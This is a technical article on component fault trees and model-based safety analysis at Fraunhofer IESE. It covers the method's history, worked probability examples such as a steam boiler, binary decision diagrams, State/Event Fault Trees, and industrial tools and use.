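# Component Fault Trees and model-based safety analysis at Fraunhofer IESE

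## Fault trees and the problem of dividing them, up to 2003

A component fault tree is a diagram of how one part of a technical system can fail. It has marked inputs and outputs through which failures arrive from neighbouring parts and pass on to others, so engineers can assemble the fault analysis of a whole system from the analyses of its parts. Kaiser, Liggesmeyer and Mackel presented the idea at an Australian workshop in 2003 and published it in *A New Component Concept for Fault Trees* (2004). Fraunhofer IESE, the Institute for Experimental Software Engineering in Kaiserslautern, became the main centre for research on component fault trees. It belongs to the Fraunhofer Society, a large German organisation for applied research.

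### From a hazard down to its causes

Safety engineers distinguish between faults, failures, failure modes and hazards. A fault is a defect inside a part, such as a cracked solder joint or a wrong line of code. A failure is the event in which the part stops doing what its specification requires, and a part can have a fault for years without failing. A failure mode is one way in which a part's behaviour deviates from its specification. For example, a temperature sensor may send no reading or a wrong one. The difference matters because a controller can detect a missing reading far more easily than a plausible wrong one. A hazard is a state of the whole system in which an accident depends only on circumstances outside the system's control. A car whose brakes do not respond is in a hazardous state because whether it hits anything depends on the road ahead.

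Fault tree analysis works backwards from a hazard. In *Fault Tree Analysis*, a survey of more than 150 papers, Ruijters and Stoelinga trace the technique to Bell Labs in the 1960s, where engineers used it on a ballistic missile. The analyst writes the hazard at the top, as the top event, and looks for what could directly cause it. An OR gate joins the causes if any one of them is enough, and an AND gate joins them if they have to occur together. The analyst then treats each cause in the same way, usually moving upstream from the motor or valve that does the damage to the controller that commands it and the sensor that supplies the controller's data. The search stops at basic events, which are causes that the analyst does not break down further. Each basic event usually gets a probability.

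The finished tree shows which combinations of basic events are dangerous. A minimal cut set is a set of basic events that together cause the top event, but no longer do so if any one of them is removed. Ruijters and Stoelinga give the example of a computer with one data bus, one power supply, two processors and three memory units, which can tolerate the failure of one processor and one memory unit. While the computer is in use, a failure of the bus alone stops it, so the bus is a single point of failure. Losing all three memory units also stops it, but that set is not minimal because losing any two is enough.

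### The arithmetic, and when it goes wrong

If the inputs of a gate have the probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ, the probability of its output is

AND: p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

OR: 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

The output event of an OR gate fails to occur only if none of the input events occurs. The OR formula therefore multiplies the probabilities that each input event does not occur and subtracts the product from one.

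For example, a laptop fails if the mains power is down and the battery is empty, or if the processor is defective. Mains failure has a probability of 0.1, an empty battery 0.2 and a defective processor 0.3. The AND gate gives 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. The OR gate above it gives 1 − (1 − 0.02) × (1 − 0.3) = 1 − 0.98 × 0.7 = 0.314.

Such a number is mostly useful for comparing designs. Halving the probability of a defective processor lowers the result to 0.167, while halving the probability of an empty battery only lowers it to 0.307. Adding up the probabilities of the minimal cut sets gives a quick approximation, here 0.02 + 0.3 = 0.32, but it works well only when failures are rare. Ruijters and Stoelinga give the example of ten independent cut sets with a probability of 0.1 each, where the sum is 1 and the true value is 0.65.

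Both gate formulas hold only if the inputs are independent, meaning that the occurrence of one does not change the probabilities of the others. The survey gives a counterexample in which one event of probability 0.1 feeds both inputs of an AND gate. The gate's output occurs exactly when the event does, so its probability is 0.1, but multiplying the input probabilities gives 0.01.

A shared power supply has a similar effect to that gate, which nobody would draw on purpose. The computer above can serve as an example if the bus and the memory are ignored and each of the two processors and the power supply fails with probability 0.1. A processing unit is down if its processor or the supply fails, which has a probability of 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19. Multiplying the figures for the two units gives 0.0361 for the loss of both. The correct figure comes from treating the supply's failure and its normal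 operation as separate cases. The supply fails with probability 0.1, and then both units are down. It works with probability 0.9, and then both units are down only if both processors fail, which has a probability of 0.01. The total is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109, about three times the figure from simple multiplication. The error is dangerous because it makes the computer look more reliable than it is. Programs that use binary decision diagrams, which are graphs of yes-or-no branchings, handle repeated events correctly by splitting on one event after another in the same way.

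The loss of both units through the supply is a common cause failure, the failure of several parts from one shared cause. The second processor lets the computer survive the loss of the first, but not the loss of the power supply. Software can account for the shared supply if the analyst has entered it under both units and marked the two entries as one event. Common causes that are missing from the tree are harder to handle. Ruijters and Stoelinga give the example of a spare from the same manufacturer as the part it replaces, with the same manufacturing defect in both. No algorithm can find such a cause from the tree alone. Someone who knows the parts has to search the cut sets for shared weaknesses and add each one as a basic event, joined by an OR gate to every failure it can cause.

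### Why the tree does not divide like the design

Fault trees of real systems get large, and engineers would like to split them up, as they do with everything else in a large system. They can easily split the drawing by ending a branch with a triangle, which means that the branch continues on another page. Splitting the calculation is harder, because an analyst can calculate a subtree separately only if nothing in it occurs anywhere else in the tree. The analyst can then replace the subtree in the main tree with a single basic event of the same probability. The power branch of the laptop meets this condition and could be replaced with an event of probability 0.02.

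Suppose, however, that a short circuit in the laptop's mains adapter both cuts off the supply and burns out the processor. The short circuit then belongs under both the power branch and the processor branch, so neither branch is independent any more. The smallest independent subtree that contains the adapter is the entire tree.

Most components resemble the adapter. They draw power from one neighbour, take data from another and send results to a third, so their failures spread along the same connections. A component also has several failure modes, which appear in different places. The laptop's battery appears under "no power" when it is empty. If the manufacturer draws a second tree for the top event "laptop catches fire", the battery appears there because it overheats. Neither tree has a branch that represents the whole battery. Kaiser and colleagues criticised the ordinary technique because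 its modules follow the hierarchy of failure influences, while engineers divide the system by its architecture.

The mismatch causes the most trouble when the design changes. Höfig, Joanni and colleagues (2018), in *Model-based Reliability and Safety*, describe an anonymized industrial system that combines sensor readings with satellite positions. The data travel over redundant channels to an interface, which compares them and passes them to a processing unit. The analysts had three top events: loss of position data, partial loss, and erroneous data. The trees for loss and partial loss were identical except for one gate. An engineer who changes the channel interface therefore has to work out which top events are affected and revise each tree, repeating much of the same analysis. An ordinary tree also gives little guidance on where to add a new cause. An analyst can insert it at the right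 place, deep in the tree, or simply attach it to the top OR gate. The second approach still produces a numerical result, but the tree no longer shows where the failure originates.

Zeller, Ratiu and Höfig (2021), in *Towards the Adoption of Model-based Engineering for the Development of Safety-critical Systems*, report the same burden from projects at Siemens. After each modification, the safety engineer has to review all the fault trees completely, along with the FMEA tables (failure mode and effects analysis, which lists how each part can fail and with what consequence). For trains that share a common platform, a change to one part affects several analysis documents. Both papers come from engineers who favour component fault trees, and neither measures the extra work, so its extent remains uncertain. It is harder to dispute that some of this work is unavoidable. Papadopoulos, Grante and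 colleagues (2005), in *Continuous Assessment of Designs and Re-use in Model-Based Safety Analysis*, argue that even a minor reconfiguration requires a new analysis, because it may create a dangerous dependency between functions that had none before.

Mauri (2000) had already made this complaint in *Integrating Safety Analysis Techniques, Supporting Identification of Common Cause Failures*, a doctoral thesis at the University of York. Mauri observed that analysts applied different techniques at different stages of a project, to models with different levels of detail, and that the results were often inconsistent. Analysts usually studied hardware and software separately, and how a failure in one related to a failure in the other tended to remain vague.

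### Two earlier answers

York had by then produced two methods that attach failure logic to components. The first, the Failure Propagation and Transformation Notation of 1993, represents each module of a system as a box, with the failures that can enter it on one side and the failures that can leave it on the other. Logical equations in the box state which incoming failures and internal faults lead to each outgoing failure. The notation has five failure types: an output can come too early, come too late, have the wrong value, appear without a request, or be missing. A module may pass a failure on, absorb it, or transform it into another type. For example, if a module discards data that arrive late, a late input becomes a missing output. Connected boxes show how failures travel through the system. The boxes were hard to maintain because they were documented separately from the design, and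 only the analyst's diligence kept the two consistent.

HiP-HOPS (Hierarchically Performed Hazard Origin and Propagation Studies) followed in 1999 and put the failure logic into the design model itself. This is model-based safety analysis, which is built on, or generated from, the same models that engineers use for the design. Zeller and colleagues give HiP-HOPS and component fault trees as their two examples of design models with failure logic attached. Other researchers have tried to derive fault trees by model checking, an exhaustive computer search through the states that a model of the system can reach, but Zeller and colleagues write that industry had not adopted those approaches.

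Papadopoulos and colleagues explain HiP-HOPS with a computer-controlled valve that stays closed unless the control signal is 1. The engineer first considers how the flow at the outlet could deviate from what is intended, for example by being missing, unwanted, too high, too low, too early or too late, and then writes down the local causes of each deviation. Flow is missing if the valve is blocked or stuck closed, if no flow arrives at the inlet, or if the control signal is too low. The first two causes lie in the valve and have estimated failure rates, 1 × 10⁻⁶ for a blockage and 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ for sticking closed. The other two come from outside, and the engineer need not know what the valve is connected to.

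Once every component has such expressions, a program builds the fault trees. It starts at a system output and works backwards through the connections in the model. Where the valve's expression refers to missing flow at the inlet, the program moves to the component upstream, inserts that component's causes of missing output, and continues until nothing remains to trace. Two branches that lead back to the same component share its basic events, so if one input feeds two channels that the designers took to be independent, the generated tree contains the common dependency even if nobody remembered it. The tree includes only dependencies that are in the model, so HiP-HOPS would also miss the manufacturing defect in part and spare. The program can then use the trees to compute minimal cut sets, and probabilities where failure rates exist, or convert them into an FMEA table.

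A design change now starts as a local edit. Papadopoulos and colleagues give the example of a function with one input and one output, for which an unrequested output would be catastrophic and a missing one harmless. The designers add a monitor that detects an unrequested output and silences the function. The function previously had one expression for a missing output and another for an unrequested one, but now has a single expression, in which an unrequested input leads to a missing output. The engineer rewrites that annotation, keeps those of the unaffected functions, and reruns the program.

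Reusing annotations from one product in another takes more care. The valve's annotations can serve as a template, perhaps with adjusted failure rates, because the valve has few connections and performs the same simple operation wherever it is installed. Papadopoulos and colleagues expect that annotations for sensors and actuators can be reused in the same way, and they explicitly link this kind of reuse to the components' simplicity. HiP-HOPS later found a market, with over 30 licences according to the University of Hull's *HiP-HOPS* case study.

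In HiP-HOPS, the engineer writes and maintains tables of expressions, and the program produces the fault tree at the end. Kaiser, Liggesmeyer and Mäckel still had the engineer draw the fault trees, but made each tree correspond to a component.

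## The component fault tree and how it is calculated, 2003 to 2007

In the 2003 paper, Kaiser and colleagues call the marked inputs and outputs of a component fault tree its ports. Mathematically, the tree is a logical function from the input ports and internal events to the output ports. Engineers can keep the components in libraries for later projects.

The Hasso Plattner Institute in Potsdam developed the proof of concept, a Windows program called UWG3, with Siemens and DaimlerChrysler as partners, so the method did not start in Kaiserslautern. By 2005, Kaiser was publishing from Fraunhofer IESE. The paper reports case studies in which component fault trees gave the same results as ordinary fault trees and were clearer and more intuitive to draw. Anyone can check logically that the results are the same, but the claim that the trees were clearer and more intuitive was the inventors' own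 judgement.

### What the tree of a component contains

Reiter, Zeller and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Component Fault Trees using Error Effect Simulations*, spell out the definition in terms of sets. A system consists of components, each with a set of inports and a set of outports, and of connections that each lead from an outport of one component to an inport of another. Every inport has a set of input failure modes and every outport a set of output failure modes. The component also has its own basic events, to which the engineer can assign failure rates. AND and OR gates link all of these. A component with m input failure modes, k basic events and n output failure modes therefore has n Boolean functions

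f₁, …, fₙ : {0, 1}ᵐ⁺ᵏ → {0, 1}

where 1 means that the failure is present and 0 that it is absent.

In the 2003 version, each port stands for a single failure. In the later definition, a port is a place where data or power crosses the component's boundary, and several failures can occur there. For example, Reiter and colleagues analyse a driver assistance system whose camera can send a frozen picture, corrupted pixels or no picture, or take pictures at irregular intervals. Linking the ports to design drawings in languages such as UML came later.

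The laptop battery appeared in one ordinary fault tree because it was empty and in another because it overheated. A component fault tree can have several outputs, so a single one can cover both failure modes, with an output for each. A basic event inside the battery can lead to both.

A component connects to its neighbours only through the failure modes at its ports, so an engineer can redraw the inside of a component without changing any other tree, as long as the list of failure modes at its ports stays the same. A component can also contain smaller components, whose ports the engineer connects to each other and to the ports of the enclosing component.

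### The steam boiler

A 2005 book chapter that lists Kaiser's affiliation as Fraunhofer IESE contains an example small enough to calculate by hand. Three sensors monitor a steam boiler. A controller compares their signals and opens two valves if at least two sensors signal that it should. The hazard is that both valves stay shut when they should open.

The engineer draws three component fault trees. A sensor fails to give its signal if it has either of two defects, a or b. The controller fails to send its command if it has a hardware fault, h, or if at least two of its three inputs are missing. A valve stays shut if it has either of two defects, c or d, or if no command arrives. With ∨ for OR and ∧ for AND, the three functions are

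sensor: a ∨ b

controller: h ∨ (in₁ ∧ in₂) ∨ (in₁ ∧ in₃) ∨ (in₂ ∧ in₃)

valve: c ∨ d ∨ in

These trees describe types of component. The boiler has three instances of the sensor type and two of the valve type, and each instance gets its own copy of the basic events because defects in different sensors are independent. The five basic events the engineer drew become eleven: six in the sensors, one in the controller and four in the valves.

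A program obtains an ordinary fault tree much as HiP-HOPS does, by working backwards from the top event and replacing each input failure mode with the logic of the output failure mode connected to it, until only gates and basic events are left. Write K for a missing command and V₁ and V₂ for a defect in the first and second valve. The top event is

(V₁ ∨ K) ∧ (V₂ ∨ K) = K ∨ (V₁ ∧ V₂)

Both valves stay shut if the command is missing or if both valves are themselves defective. This gives 17 minimal cut sets. The hardware fault h is one by itself. Failures of two sensors give 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 more, because there are three possible pairs and each sensor has two possible defects. Defects in both valves add 2 × 2 = 4. The hardware fault is the main concern, because neither the third sensor nor the second valve protects the boiler from it.

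Every component fault tree can be flattened in this way, so component fault trees have the same expressive power as ordinary ones, as Reiter and colleagues point out. The method changes how people divide the work and where they make corrections. The backward search also has to end. In a real boiler, the valves affect the conditions that the sensors measure, and an engineer who drew that influence as a path for failures would create a cycle in which a failure is among its own causes, which plain Boolean substitution cannot resolve.

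Flattening can also make a tree hard to read. Höfig and colleagues describe a system with two channels, each with two control units that receive steering signals by radio and two actuators that carry them out. A cross link joins the channels. If the control units fail in one channel and the actuators fail in the other, the system still works, because the remaining control units can drive the remaining actuators across the link. The analysts needed some time to be sure that their hand-drawn fault tree was correct. In the component fault tree, nearly all the difficulty was in one component, the switch that distributes the signals. The ordinary tree they generated from the component fault tree was logically identical to the hand-drawn one but not easy to understand. This is a drawback for certification, since authorities often still require an ordinary fault tree.

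### Calculating the boiler

Suppose that each of the eleven basic events has a probability of 0.1 and that all are independent. A sensor fails with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19. The probability that at least two of the three fail is

3 × 0.19² × 0.81 + 0.19³ = 0.0946

The command is missing if this happens or the controller has its hardware fault, which gives 1 − 0.9 × (1 − 0.0946) = 0.1851. Both valves are defective with probability 0.19² = 0.0361. The hazard therefore has the probability

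1 − (1 − 0.1851) × (1 − 0.0361) = 0.2145

An engineer who assumed that the two valves fail independently might multiply their probabilities. Each valve stays shut with probability 1 − 0.81 × (1 − 0.1851) = 0.3400, and the hazard requires both to stay shut, so the engineer would get 0.3400 × 0.3400 = 0.1156, little more than half the correct value. But the valves share a command, as the computer's processors shared a power supply. Multiplying would be correct only if the boiler had two controllers and six sensors.

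The mistake gets worse as the parts get better:

| Probability of each basic event | Correct result | Multiplying the two valve figures | Adding up the 17 cut sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2145 | 0.1156 | 0.2600 |
| 0.01 | 0.01155 | 0.00095 | 0.01160 |

When the parts are reliable, the multiplication makes the boiler look twelve times safer than it is, while the sum of the cut sets is almost exact and slightly overestimates the risk. A supplier who wants to keep a component's internals secret therefore cannot just provide one probability per output. The calculation must also account for any event that affects two outputs and any output that feeds two neighbouring components.

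The chapter gives 0.1014 as the result when every event has a probability of 0.1. This is too low for its own model, though the error does not affect the method. The hardware fault alone contributes 0.1, and in the remaining nine tenths of cases the valve defects add 0.9 × 0.0361 = 0.0325, before the sensors are counted. The formulas yield 0.1014 if the hardware fault has a probability of 0.1 and the other ten events have 0.01 each, so the result was probably calculated from those values and mislabelled.

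Copying a component type also assumes that the copies fail independently, which the drawing does not show. Höfig and colleagues recommend starting the analysis of redundant parts by doubling the component fault tree, but warn against doing so without a precise search for common causes. In the boiler example, if every basic event has probability 0.01, adding a manufacturing defect of the same probability that disables all three sensors together raises the probability of the hazard from 0.0116 to 0.0214. This defect belongs to no single sensor, so the engineer has to model it outside the sensor type and connect it to all three instances through an additional input failure mode.

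### Binary decision diagrams

The boiler example was easy to calculate because its formula could be rearranged until every event appeared only once. A program needs a procedure that works for any tree. For this, the 2003 paper refers to binary decision diagrams, which were already used for ordinary fault trees.

Kemmann (2010), in *Stochastic models & analyses for embedded systems evaluation*, a set of slides from Fraunhofer IESE, demonstrates the procedure on the laptop example used earlier, with probabilities of 0.2 for an empty battery, 0.3 for a defective power supply and 0.1 for defective hardware. The diagram first branches on the battery. If the battery is empty and the power supply is defective, the laptop is down (0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06). If the battery is empty but the power supply works, the laptop is down only if the hardware is defective (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.014). If the battery is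 charged, the power supply doesn't matter, and the laptop is again down only if the hardware is defective (0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08). No two of these cases can occur together, so adding their probabilities gives the exact probability that the laptop is down, 0.154.

For the boiler, a program can begin with the controller's hardware fault, which has probability 0.1. If the fault is present, the hazard is certain. If it is absent, the program checks the sensors. The probability that the controller works but at least two sensors fail is 0.9 × 0.0946 = 0.0851. If the controller and enough sensors work, the hazard occurs only when both valves are defective, which adds 0.9 × 0.9054 × 0.0361 = 0.0294. The three figures add up to a hazard probability of 0.2145. The shared controller causes no error because the program determines its state once, before checking either valve.

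A complete list of cases for eleven events would have 2¹¹ = 2,048 lines. The diagram is far smaller because different combinations of earlier events often leave the outcome depending on the remaining events in the same way, so their branches can lead to the same point. For example, if exactly one of the first two sensors has failed, the outcome depends on the third sensor and then perhaps on the valves, regardless of which one failed. With the events in the order used here, the whole boiler needs 13 branching points. A poor order can make the diagram of a large system too big to store.

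### Order, time and repair

A Boolean function represents only whether events have occurred, not their order, how long a condition lasted, or whether someone repaired the part in the meantime. For example, a pump may have a spare and a switch that brings in the spare when the pump fails. If the switch breaks before the pump, the spare can't take over. But if the pump fails first, the spare is already running, and a later defect in the switch does no harm. An AND gate over "pump fails" and "switch fails" counts both sequences as system failures. If both parts have the same constant failure rate, each order is equally likely, so the gate overstates the probability of system failure by a factor of two.

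Joanne Dugan, Salvatore Bavuso and Mark Boyd had responded to this problem in the early 1990s with dynamic fault trees. These have additional gates, including gates for spare parts and a priority-AND, whose output occurs only if the inputs fail in a given order. Kemmann describes a program that solves these trees by dividing them into independent modules. It uses binary decision diagrams for modules with only ordinary gates and converts the others into Markov chains. A Markov chain lists all the states a system can be in and the rates at which it moves between them. The number of states can grow exponentially with the number of basic events, and modules that share an event cannot be solved separately. Binary decision diagrams have since become more common for dynamic fault trees too, judging by the full title of *BDDs Strike Back* (2022), which refers to efficient analysis of both static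 and dynamic fault trees.

Kaiser took a different approach and extended the component fault tree. Kaiser and Gramlich presented the idea in *State-Event-Fault-Trees* (2004) at a conference in Potsdam. Kaiser developed it in a Kaiserslautern dissertation, *State event fault trees* (2006). The journal version, *State/event fault trees* (Kaiser, Gramlich and Förster, 2007), added a case study of a fire alarm.

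The new model distinguishes states from events, which an ordinary fault tree treats alike. A state, such as "the alarm is out of order", lasts for some time. An event, such as "a fire breaks out", happens in an instant and can move a component from one state to another. Some events occur at random with a constant rate, like the failure of an electronic part. Others occur after a fixed delay, like a timer running out, or when a different component triggers them. The ports also have types, so that an engineer connects states with states and events with events. Software engineers already use similar state diagrams to describe how programs behave, and one purpose of the model was to show such a diagram and random hardware failures in the same drawing.

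*Qualitative Analyse der funktionalen Sicherheit software-intensiver Systeme mittels SEFT's*, a set of slides by Roth and Liggesmeyer, shows a fire alarm drawn in this way. The top event is an undetected fire. Its gate joins an event with a state, because a fire goes undetected if it breaks out while the alarm is not ready. An alarm failure after the fire department arrived would not cause the top event. The alarm unit fails at a rate of once every ten hours, and a watchdog timer monitors it.

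That failure rate is deliberately high to make the effect of time easy to see. If nobody restarts the unit, the probability that it has failed by the tenth hour is 1 − e⁻¹ = 0.63. With an instantaneous restart every hour, the unit is out of order for 4.8 per cent of the time on average. A fault tree with one basic event called "alarm unit failed" can use either number, but the analyst must first calculate it outside the tree.

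A program calculates a State/Event Fault Tree by translating it into a Petri net, a network in which tokens move from place to place. A token in a place means that the corresponding state holds. Transitions move the tokens immediately, after a fixed delay or after a random time. The probability of the top event is the probability that a token is in the place that represents it.

This added precision requires much more computation. If each of the boiler's eleven basic events could either have occurred or not, even this small example would have 2,048 states when translated into such a net, compared with 13 branching points in the binary decision diagram. Simulating the net instead of solving it avoids the problem of size, as Kemmann notes, but makes the result less precise, which is a drawback for hazards that should occur once in a million hours. State/Event Fault Trees also began as a method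 for obtaining probabilities. A Kaiserslautern thesis, *Qualitative reliability analysis of software-controlled systems using state/event fault trees* (2017), added qualitative analysis more than ten years later.

### Experiments in Kaiserslautern

By 2013 neither dynamic fault trees nor State/Event Fault Trees had found the wide use their inventors had hoped for. In *Empirical Evaluation of State Event Fault Tree and Dynamic Fault Tree*, Mouaffo, Jamboti and Taibi (2013) looked for reasons in a controlled experiment at the University of Kaiserslautern. Eight students and six researchers were randomly divided into two groups of seven. Each group learned one of the two techniques and used it for three increasingly difficult tasks on a system that helps elderly people live at home. Mouaffo, Jamboti and Taibi expected State/Event Fault Trees to do better.

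The group using State/Event Fault Trees was slower, averaging 13, 21 and 27 minutes on the three tasks, compared with 8, 9 and 18 for the group using dynamic fault trees. Only the difference in the second task was statistically significant (p = 0.002). The State/Event Fault Tree models scored higher for quality, averaging 7.4, 5.9 and 3.9, compared with 6.7, 4.9 and 3.2 for the dynamic fault trees. None of these differences was significant, and with seven people in each group, only a very large one could have been. Participants mostly rated dynamic fault trees as easier to understand and felt surer that they had modelled everything when using them, though these differences could also have been due to chance.

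The comparison was also uneven because dynamic fault trees look much like the ordinary fault trees that the students knew from their lectures. Mouaffo and colleagues concluded from the feedback that the group using dynamic fault trees had understood its technique better. They also reported poorly motivated students, badly completed questionnaires and missing times. Their most useful observation was that State/Event Fault Trees made it easy to make a local change but hard to keep the whole failure scenario in mind, while dynamic fault trees gave a quick overview but made it difficult to find the place to change.

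*Empirical Evaluation of State Event Fault Tree and Fault Tree* (2013) reports a further experiment by the same team, in which students modelled a car's adaptive cruise control twice, once with State/Event Fault Trees and once with ordinary fault trees combined with Markov chains. Half of them began with one technique and half with the other. On a scale from 0.2 to 1, the students' median rating for how completely they had captured the system was 0.80 with State/Event Fault Trees and 0.70 with the combination. The difference came from the students who had used State/Event Fault Trees first, since the others rated both techniques the same. State/Event Fault Trees ranked last of the three techniques in efficiency.

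Neither experiment can show whether dividing a fault tree by components helps, because State/Event Fault Trees also differ from both alternatives in how they handle states. They draw states together with the failure logic, while dynamic fault trees do not show states and the combination with Markov chains keeps them in a separate model. A participant who struggled with the mixed notation would have been slow even if the components worked well.

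## Design models, industrial use and experiments, 2008 to 2026

The component fault tree of 2003 followed the system's architecture, but it was still a separate drawing that the engineer had to keep consistent with the design by hand. In *Integrating safety analyses and component-based design* (2008), Dominik Domis and Mario Trapp proposed attaching the safety analysis to the component models that software developers already used to manage complexity. They noted that more and more standards required safety analyses of software architectures, which engineers had previously treated as black boxes, and that such analyses easily become slow and error-prone. Their *Component-based abstraction in fault tree analysis* (2009) extended the idea to a hierarchy of components, so that engineers could refine the fault analysis as the architect filled in the contents of a component first drawn as a single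 box.

### Fault trees inside the design model

In 2011 Rasmus Adler, Domis and five colleagues connected component fault trees to UML, the most common drawing language for software design. In the resulting form, the component integrated fault tree, each design component can have its own fault tree, whose failure modes belong to the component's ports. A connection between two ports then shows both where data flow and where failures can spread. In 2018 the developers of the two forms agreed to call both component fault trees.

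The link matters most when the design changes. In Fraunhofer IESE's own program, safeTbox, a port that a designer adds to a component also appears in the linked fault tree, according to the version 3.0 release notes, *safety modeling tool safeTbox*. If the designers of the steam boiler gave the controller a fourth input, for the water level, the new port would appear in the controller's fault tree with no logic connected to it. The safety engineer would still have to decide what effect a missing or wrong water level reading has.

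The program keeps the ports consistent, but it does not force the engineer to include every design component in the fault tree. IESE's developers left out such a check on purpose, because engineers often omit components that play no part in the hazard. A reviewer therefore has to judge whether a missing component is irrelevant or was forgotten.

### Failures that travel in a circle

A fault tree that follows the design also contains the design's feedback loops, such as the one from the steam boiler's valves back to its sensors. Loops also occur without this kind of control. The patent text *Integrated Model-Based Safety Analysis* describes two processing components that interact until they have a result for the actuator, so a failure in either can affect the other.

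The boiler, reduced to one sensor and one valve, can serve as an example. The valve stays shut (V) if it has a defect c or if the sensor gives no signal (S). Suppose that the pressure behind a shut valve can destroy the sensor, which otherwise fails only through a defect a. Then

V = c ∨ S

S = a ∨ V

Substituting the second line into the first gives V = c ∨ a ∨ V. The valve's failure is now one of its own causes, so a program that keeps substituting never finishes.

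Siemens holds a patent on a remedy, *Ring-closures in fault trees* (2021), by Höfig, Menu and Zeller. The program works backwards from the top event and checks at each step whether it has returned to a failure it has already passed. It replaces the repeated failure with FALSE if it feeds an OR gate and with TRUE if it feeds an AND gate, so that the gate's other inputs decide the result. The inventors argue that "if the pump fails, the pump fails" contains no information, so removing it loses nothing. In the boiler, the result is V = c ∨ a, which is correct because the damage a shut valve does to the sensor is not a further reason for the valve to be shut.

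The rule for AND gates is cautious. Suppose that a processor sends a wrong command (P) only if it has a fault p and a second processor is also wrong, and that the second is wrong whenever the first is. This gives P = p ∧ P. Replacing the repeated P with FALSE would remove the failure from the analysis. The rule replaces it with TRUE instead, so the fault p is enough to cause the failure. The tree may then list a fault that could only prolong an existing failure, but it does not lose a cause.

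Höfig and colleagues found earlier methods less satisfactory. A 1997 method deletes the repeated combination, which can make the result too optimistic, with an error that grows with the number of loops. Other researchers unrolled the loop until the cut sets stopped changing, but could not prove that this would always happen. A 2012 method requires information about whether the equipment at the point where a loop closes was running or on standby, which a program that assembles the tree automatically may not have. A later patent text, *Ring-closures in fault trees and normalized representation*, describes putting a placeholder variable in the loop so that standard algorithms can simplify the rest of the tree. None of these methods shows whether the feedback would correct an error or amplify it, because a Boolean model does not represent time.

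### Dependencies without a port

Designers often describe software and hardware in separate layers. One layer shows which software functions exchange data, and the other shows the processors, memory and batteries. A function depends on the processor that runs it, but no data connection joins the two, so the fault tree has no path between them. Adding ports to connect them would tie the layers together and defeat the purpose of separating them.

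The Siemens method ALFRED (Architecture Layer Failure Dependencies), which its developers first presented in 2015, adds the missing link to the analysis and leaves the design unchanged. Höfig, Zeller and Heilmann (2021), in *ALFRED*, explain it with two functions. The first fails if both of its sensor values, s₁ and s₂, are missing. The second fails if it gets no signal from the first. The first function needs the processor and the memory, while the second needs only the memory. The engineer marks these dependencies, and the program adds every failure mode of the hardware to every output failure mode of the dependent function through an OR gate. If a is a processor failure and b a memory failure, this gives

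first function: (s₁ ∧ s₂) ∨ a ∨ b

second function: (s₁ ∧ s₂) ∨ a ∨ b

The second function also fails when the processor does, because it depends on the first.

This overestimates the risk. For example, an ultrasonic sensor can miss an obstacle or report one that is not there. ALFRED would add a dead battery as a cause of both failures, although a sensor without power is unlikely to report anything. The advantage is that nobody has to work out which hardware failure leads to which software failure.

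Höfig, Zeller and Heilmann tried the method on a radio-controlled car with two ultrasonic sensors and an emergency brake. The battery had no ports in the design, and a first list of cut sets contained pairs such as "battery of sensor 1 dead" and "battery of sensor 2 dead". Because both sensors use the same battery, the program reduced these pairs to single events. Having two sensors protects the car if one is defective, but not if the battery is flat.

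An engineer could also have put the battery's failures into the sensor type's fault tree, but the tree would then be specific to this car and harder to reuse in another.

### Tools and industrial use

safeTbox is the latest of several tools from IESE's safety department. One of its predecessors was ESSaRel, as Fraunhofer IESE's *The History of safeTbox and the safeTbox Team* recounts. The program is an extension of Enterprise Architect, a commercial design tool from Sparx Systems, and covers the whole sequence from the first hazard analysis to the final safety argument. Version 3.3, which Fraunhofer IESE (2024) announced in January 2024, still includes component fault trees and changes how the program displays them.

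IESE's developers used safeTbox on several vehicle subsystems, including exterior lights, brakes and battery management, and found that large models become hard to read. A component fault tree normally shows all hazards in one diagram. One confidential industrial model had only five hazards, but an engineer could not tell which parts belonged to which hazard. safeTbox therefore lets the engineer make a separate view for each hazard, showing only the relevant part of the underlying model.

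The developers demonstrated the use of a separate view for each hazard with a car's direction indicators. One hazard is that the driver selects left and the car signals right while the dashboard still shows left. The engineer can leave the bulbs out of the view for this hazard, because a defective bulb is very unlikely to flash in time on the wrong side. Another hazard is that the car does not signal at all while the dashboard shows that it does. A dead bulb is an obvious cause of this one. The two views shared few failure modes, because the engineers had described the failures specifically for each hazard. Separate views also make it harder to see how all the hazards interact.

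The clearest evidence of real use at Siemens comes from Höfig and colleagues, who remark that they were already using ALFRED successfully for certification tasks in the railway industry, but do not name the trains or equipment. Other Siemens work demonstrates methods without documenting their use in a product. *Model-based Safety Analysis on Capella using Component Fault Trees (CFTs)* (Zeller, 2019) links the trees to Capella, a design tool, and analyses an aircraft's wheel brakes, a standard example in the aerospace industry. The example has five top events, each with its own probability limit. For unintended braking of all wheels during take-off, the limit is 5 × 10⁻⁷ per flight while the aircraft can still stop on the runway and 5 × 10⁻⁹ once it cannot. *ArChes* (2021) is a research method that generates component fault trees automatically from function charts.

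Bosch engineers connected component fault trees to SysML, a modelling language related to UML that describes whole systems. They included diagrams of the system's structure and activity diagrams, which show the steps of a process. They tried the approach with a prototype tool on an electric power steering system and a system that recovers braking energy.

Ansys, a large vendor of engineering software, offered component fault trees as a separately installed beta version for its commercial safety tool medini analyze (Ansys, 2022) and later built them into the program. They are still in beta. According to the manual for the 2026 release, Ansys' *Component Fault Trees (CFT)*, users must still switch them on in the project settings, and the calculation of cut sets is not yet fully qualified. This is a serious restriction for a safety tool, because the cut sets are the main result. Changes also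 propagate less automatically than in safeTbox. If an engineer adds an output failure to a component, it does not appear where the component is already in use until someone runs an update command.

Some companies use component fault trees, but this use is thinly documented, and most of the evidence comes from companies that helped develop the method. Researchers from Magdeburg and Siemens wrote in 2018 that industry did not yet use component fault trees widely, and suggested that a lack of evidence for the method's benefits might be one reason.

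### Two systems from practice

In 2018, Höfig and colleagues described an attempt to supply such evidence. Engineers from Siemens and Bosch compared ordinary and component fault trees on two anonymized systems, a situation display and a two-channel control system. The display's own engineers modelled it, with some help from experts in the method.

They found it easier to locate the effects of a change. In the display, "partial loss of position data" is a failure only at the processing unit. An engineer who changes the channel interface can ignore it and deal with the two failures that the interface can pass on, instead of revising three trees.

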